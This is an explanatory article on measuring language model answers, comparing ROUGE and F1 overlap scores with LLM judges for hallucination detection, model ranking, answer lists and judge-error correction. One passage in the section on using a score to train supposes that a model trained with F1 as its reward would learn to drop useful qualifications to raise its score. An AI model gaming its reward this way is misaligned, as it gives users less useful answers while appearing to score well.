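Two measures can disagree about many individual answers and still lead to the same conclusion, because errors that affect every system equally cancel out. The choice of measure matters when its errors are related to what researchers are testing. For example, if a method for detecting wrong answers works by flagging long ones, a measure that penalizes length will make the method look better than it is.

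### Hallucination detectors

A hallucination detector scores how likely each of a language model's answers is to be false. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false. A common shortcut is to label an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L against the reference is below 0.3.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares these labels with verdicts from GPT-4o mini. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered questions from NQ-open, TriviaQA and SQuAD without seeing any passages. The researchers then tested the same detectors on the same answers against each set of labels.

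They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The table covers Mistral's answers to NQ-open, with no examples in the prompt.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge labels |
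|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The number of tokens in the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | The variety in the model's internal representations | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | The consistency of those representations across several answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | How much several answers differ in meaning | 0.836 | 0.729 |

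Perplexity's score fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which cut its lead over guessing by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084. (The paper reports a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives 31%.) Semantic entropy moved from last place in the table to first. The researchers had adapted eRank as a new detector themselves, and they present it as an example of how ROUGE can mislead people who develop methods.

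Length predicts the ROUGE labels so well because the labels themselves depend on length. If an answer of n tokens is longer than its reference of m tokens, ROUGE-L can't exceed 2m/(m + n), which is below 0.3 when n is more than about 5.7 times m. With a one-word reference, every answer of six or more words therefore counts as a hallucination. For a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference is "1813". A correct twelve-word sentence that also names Jane Austen has a ROUGE-L of 2/13, or 0.15, so it is wrongly labelled a hallucination. A detector that only counts words will make the same mistake and so agree with the label.

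Length also helps somewhat to identify false answers, which tended to be longer. With five examples in the prompt and the judge's labels, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, averaged over the three datasets. Semantic entropy had 0.732 and Eigenscore 0.694. Length still performs about as well as the complex detectors when a judge provides the labels, but none of them performs as well as it did with ROUGE labels.

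Three people checked 200 of Mistral's NQ-open answers. As a test for hallucinations, ROUGE had a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.96, while the judge had 0.74 and 0.96. These figures imply that 70 of the answers were hallucinations. ROUGE and the judge each caught 67 of them, but ROUGE also flagged 100 correct answers and the judge only 24. (The paper's text describes ROUGE as precise but prone to missing hallucinations, which contradicts its own table.)

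The paper also reports agreement with people of 0.14 for ROUGE and 0.72 for the judge, values that match Cohen's κ. These values don't apply to Mistral's answers in general, because the researchers deliberately included cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Judging by the published figures, such cases made up at least 38% of the sample.

The cut-off partly explains the bad labels. When judge verdicts were the labels and the prompt contained no examples, ROUGE scores had an average AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral. BERTScore had only 0.77 and 0.73, so switching to that learned metric would not have solved the problem.

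### Do examples in the prompt help?

The same study reports how many answers were right according to each set of labels, with and without five examples of short answers in the prompt. The researchers don't discuss the comparison, but it leads to opposite conclusions:

| Dataset and model | ROUGE: without → with examples | Judge: without → with examples |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-open, Llama | 24.2% → 28.1% | 43.2% → 29.2% |
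| NQ-open, Mistral | 7.8% → 20.9% | 39.0% → 35.8% |
| SQuAD, Llama | 20.2% → 22.0% | 25.0% → 18.3% |
| SQuAD, Mistral | 5.8% → 16.0% | 25.3% → 22.6% |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 58.8% → 63.7% | 71.1% → 69.4% |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 29.0% → 53.8% | 64.8% → 69.7% |

Adding the examples raised the ROUGE score in all six cases but lowered the judge's score in five. Shorter answers probably account for most of the rise in ROUGE. The judge's scores fell partly because Llama declined to answer more often when it had examples (692 times instead of 139 on NQ-open), and a refusal counts as wrong.

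The choice of measure also changes which model ranks higher. With examples in the prompt, Llama scores higher than Mistral on NQ-open and SQuAD under ROUGE, but lower under the judge.

The choice of labels mattered least when the answers were in the expected form. When the prompt included examples, almost the same share of Llama's NQ-open answers counted as correct under ROUGE as under the judge, and perplexity's average AUROC for Llama across the three datasets was 0.78 with either set of labels.

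### Different models and different versions of one model

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 876 questions about fire-safety law that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. The agency's official replies served as references, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was correct. Each model answered once without documents, once with five retrieved documents, and once with the documents that contain the answer. The table leaves out the setting with five retrieved documents.

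| Model | ROUGE-L: without → with the right documents | Judged correct: without → with the right documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.6 → 26.5 | 24.5% → 59.0% |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 24.7 → 38.5 | 14.0% → 47.3% |
| HyperCLOVA 1.5B | 20.1 → 25.7 | 6.8% → 26.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3 → 39.0 | 11.1% → 18.0% |
| Exaone 3.5 2.4B | 27.1 → 37.1 | 6.6% → 14.0% |

When given the right documents, Qwen3-8B had the highest ROUGE-L of the five models, but the judge accepted fewer than a third as many answers from it as from GPT-4o. ROUGE-L ranked only four of the ten pairs of models in the same order as the judge.

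For each model, however, ROUGE-L and judged correctness ranked the three settings in the same order. A team could therefore have used ROUGE-L alone to tell whether better documents improved its system, but not by how much. GPT-4o gained 8 points of ROUGE-L and 34 points of judged correctness, while Qwen3-8B gained 16 points of ROUGE-L and 7 points of judged correctness.

### Using a score to choose or train

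A measure can also determine which outputs a user sees. When Bulian and colleagues tested F1 as a way to set the length of answer lists, they also tried BEM and other target rates. The table gives the average number of answers per list.

| Lists that must include a right answer | Length set by F1 | Length set by BEM | Length set by human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20.0 | 17.7 | 17.3 |
| 95% | 13.9 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
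| 90% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

All the lists met their targets, because a statistical correction accounts for the measure's mistakes. A user of the F1 lists would still find a right answer, but at the 90% target would have to read 60% more answers. BEM's lists were about as short as those based on human ratings.

Picking the best of many outputs is a harder test of a measure, because the top-scoring output may be good or may just have an undeservedly high score. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), selecting summaries by ROUGE improved human ratings less than selecting them by a model trained to predict people's preferences.

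Training with an overlap score as the reward should have a similar effect. Adding words lowers F1 when too few of them match the reference, so a model whose answers score 0.8 would learn to leave out any word with less than a 40% chance of matching, even if it adds a useful qualification.

### The case for keeping overlap scores

Overlap scores take very little compute, and the same script always gives the same result on the same texts. Researchers can also compare new systems with the published scores of older ones that nobody can run any more, as long as they use the same script and references.

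Scores from language-model judges are harder to reproduce. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes 45 questions for people who use these judges. Their answers should document the model's version, size and settings, the date of access, the full prompt, the cost, and how the final score is calculated. People who use a proprietary judge should also report whether there is an open alternative. A provider can change or withdraw its model, and then nobody can repeat the evaluation.

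Overlap is also accurate enough for many short answers with a fixed form, such as names and dates, and it may suit patents, where a summary has to keep defined terms. Even in these cases, small details of the scoring can affect a comparison more than the difference between the systems does. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) compares a combination of two models, Luna and Sol, with Sol alone on 1,319 school mathematics problems. The combination got about one more problem right. An audit then found that the scoring program had marked ten correct answers wrong because a unit followed the number. Nine of the ten came from Luna, so the bug could easily have reversed the result.

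Errors like this have led some developers to use model judges even for answers with a fixed form. For every task except translation, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, used three open models to compare each answer with the reference and averaged their verdicts. The paper explains that rules for extracting answers are unreliable when a model doesn't format its output correctly. Because the judges are open, other teams can rerun the same versions.

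### Exact match first, then a judge

A team can combine the two approaches in a cascade, which uses a cheap test first and an expensive one only where necessary:

1. Normalise the answer and compare it with every reference.
2. If it matches one exactly, accept it.
3. Otherwise, send the question, references and answer to a judge.
4. Add the accepted answers from both stages and divide by the number of questions.

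Ho and colleagues used their judge this way. The method works because exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer. But low overlap would be a poor reason to reject an answer without consulting the judge.

How many answers a cascade sends to the judge depends on the style of the answers. On SQuAD, exact match settled 72% of BiDAF's answers and 90% of Luke's, leaving 28% and 10% for the judge. If the judge were wrong about 8% of Luke's remaining answers, its mistakes would affect less than 1% of all Luke's answers. But only 12.6% of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers to NQ-open matched a reference, so a cascade would still send about seven out of eight to the judge.

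The first stage can also be a small trained model that passes only the cases it is unsure about to a language model judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that such cascades matched the best language model judge on seven sets of rated texts, at 6% to 47% of its cost. Having the judge check the confident cases too would catch few of the small model's errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) found that when a small model was confident and wrong, language model judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time.

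### Checking a judge against people

Before replacing an overlap score with a model judge, a team should have people rate a sample of the same answers. Chae and colleagues did this for GPT-4o's verdicts on its own answers about fire safety. Two of the researchers rated the answers while consulting the official replies and legal texts, and they agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.88). The table gives shares of all the answers they checked.

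| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers (61.2% + 27.1%). Chance agreement is 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280, or 55.3%, so κ is (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or 0.74.

Neither number shows that the judge rejected twelve times as many right answers as it accepted wrong ones. The right answers it rejected were often either more specific or less specific than the official reply. The judge was grading its own answers, so this is also some evidence that it didn't favour them.

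Two other rates describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, here 61.2/72.0, or 0.85. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 27.1/28.0, or 0.97. If a share θ of answers is really right, the judge will accept a share

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives an estimate of the true share:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

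With p = 0.621, the formula gives 0.589/0.818, or 0.72. This has to match the human figure, because the rates come from the same answers. The correction is useful for answers that people haven't rated. In the main results, the judge accepted 59.0% of GPT-4o's answers when it had the right documents. If the judge makes the same errors there, the corrected figure is 68%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted this formula from the study of imperfect medical tests and worked out its margin of error. The uncertainty comes from both the judged answers and the human sample. Chae and colleagues don't report how many answers people checked, but suppose it was 200:

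| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human ratings of 200 answers, with no judge | ±6.2 points |
| The same ratings used to correct a judge on 876 answers | ±6.7 points |
| The same ratings used to correct a judge on an unlimited number of answers | ±5.4 points |

Under this assumption, the 200 human ratings alone would give a slightly better estimate of GPT-4o's accuracy than the corrected judge on a test of this size. With unlimited test answers, using the judge would make the 200 ratings about as informative as 270.

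Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 0.85 before its corrected ratings can beat human ratings alone, however large the test. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough to do this. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

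### New systems need new human ratings

The correction still works if a new system is right more or less often than the old one, because sensitivity is measured only on right answers and specificity only on wrong ones. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the share of right answers in the human sample differed from the share in the test. But the judge's error rates have to stay the same, and they may change if the new system writes differently.

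Suppose a fire agency replaces its system with one that is also right 72% of the time but phrases its answers more like the official replies. The judge now accepts 95% of the right answers instead of 85%, and its specificity doesn't change. The new system's raw score is 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.03, or 69%, compared with 62% for the old system. Corrected with the old rates, the new system's score is 81%, so it seems nine points better than the old one when it is no better. The correction widens the false gap from seven points to nine because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.82 here.

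A weaker judge makes this divisor smaller and the false difference larger. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the divisor was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

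| Estimate | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 | – |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with one shared set of error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, with a separate human sample for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made the judge's mistake much worse and produced an interval narrow enough to look convincing. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but made the interval too wide to be useful.

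PPI++ starts from the average human rating in the sample. It adjusts that average by the difference between the judge's average on the full test and its average on the sample, giving the adjustment less weight when the judge is poor. It was the only correction here that put Gemma ahead, although it overstated the lead.

A better judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Gemma and Qwen were almost equally accurate on mathematics questions, but with the same judge the divisor was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. Qwen appeared to lead by 4.6 points in the raw verdicts and by 8.9 points after the shared correction. The difference between the two divisors could be due to chance, so a routine check would not have ruled out sharing the error rates.

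Fiedler therefore recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model and publishing them with their margins of error. If the error rates differ clearly between models, or if the judge is poor, researchers should make a weaker claim rather than choose whichever correction gives the best result.
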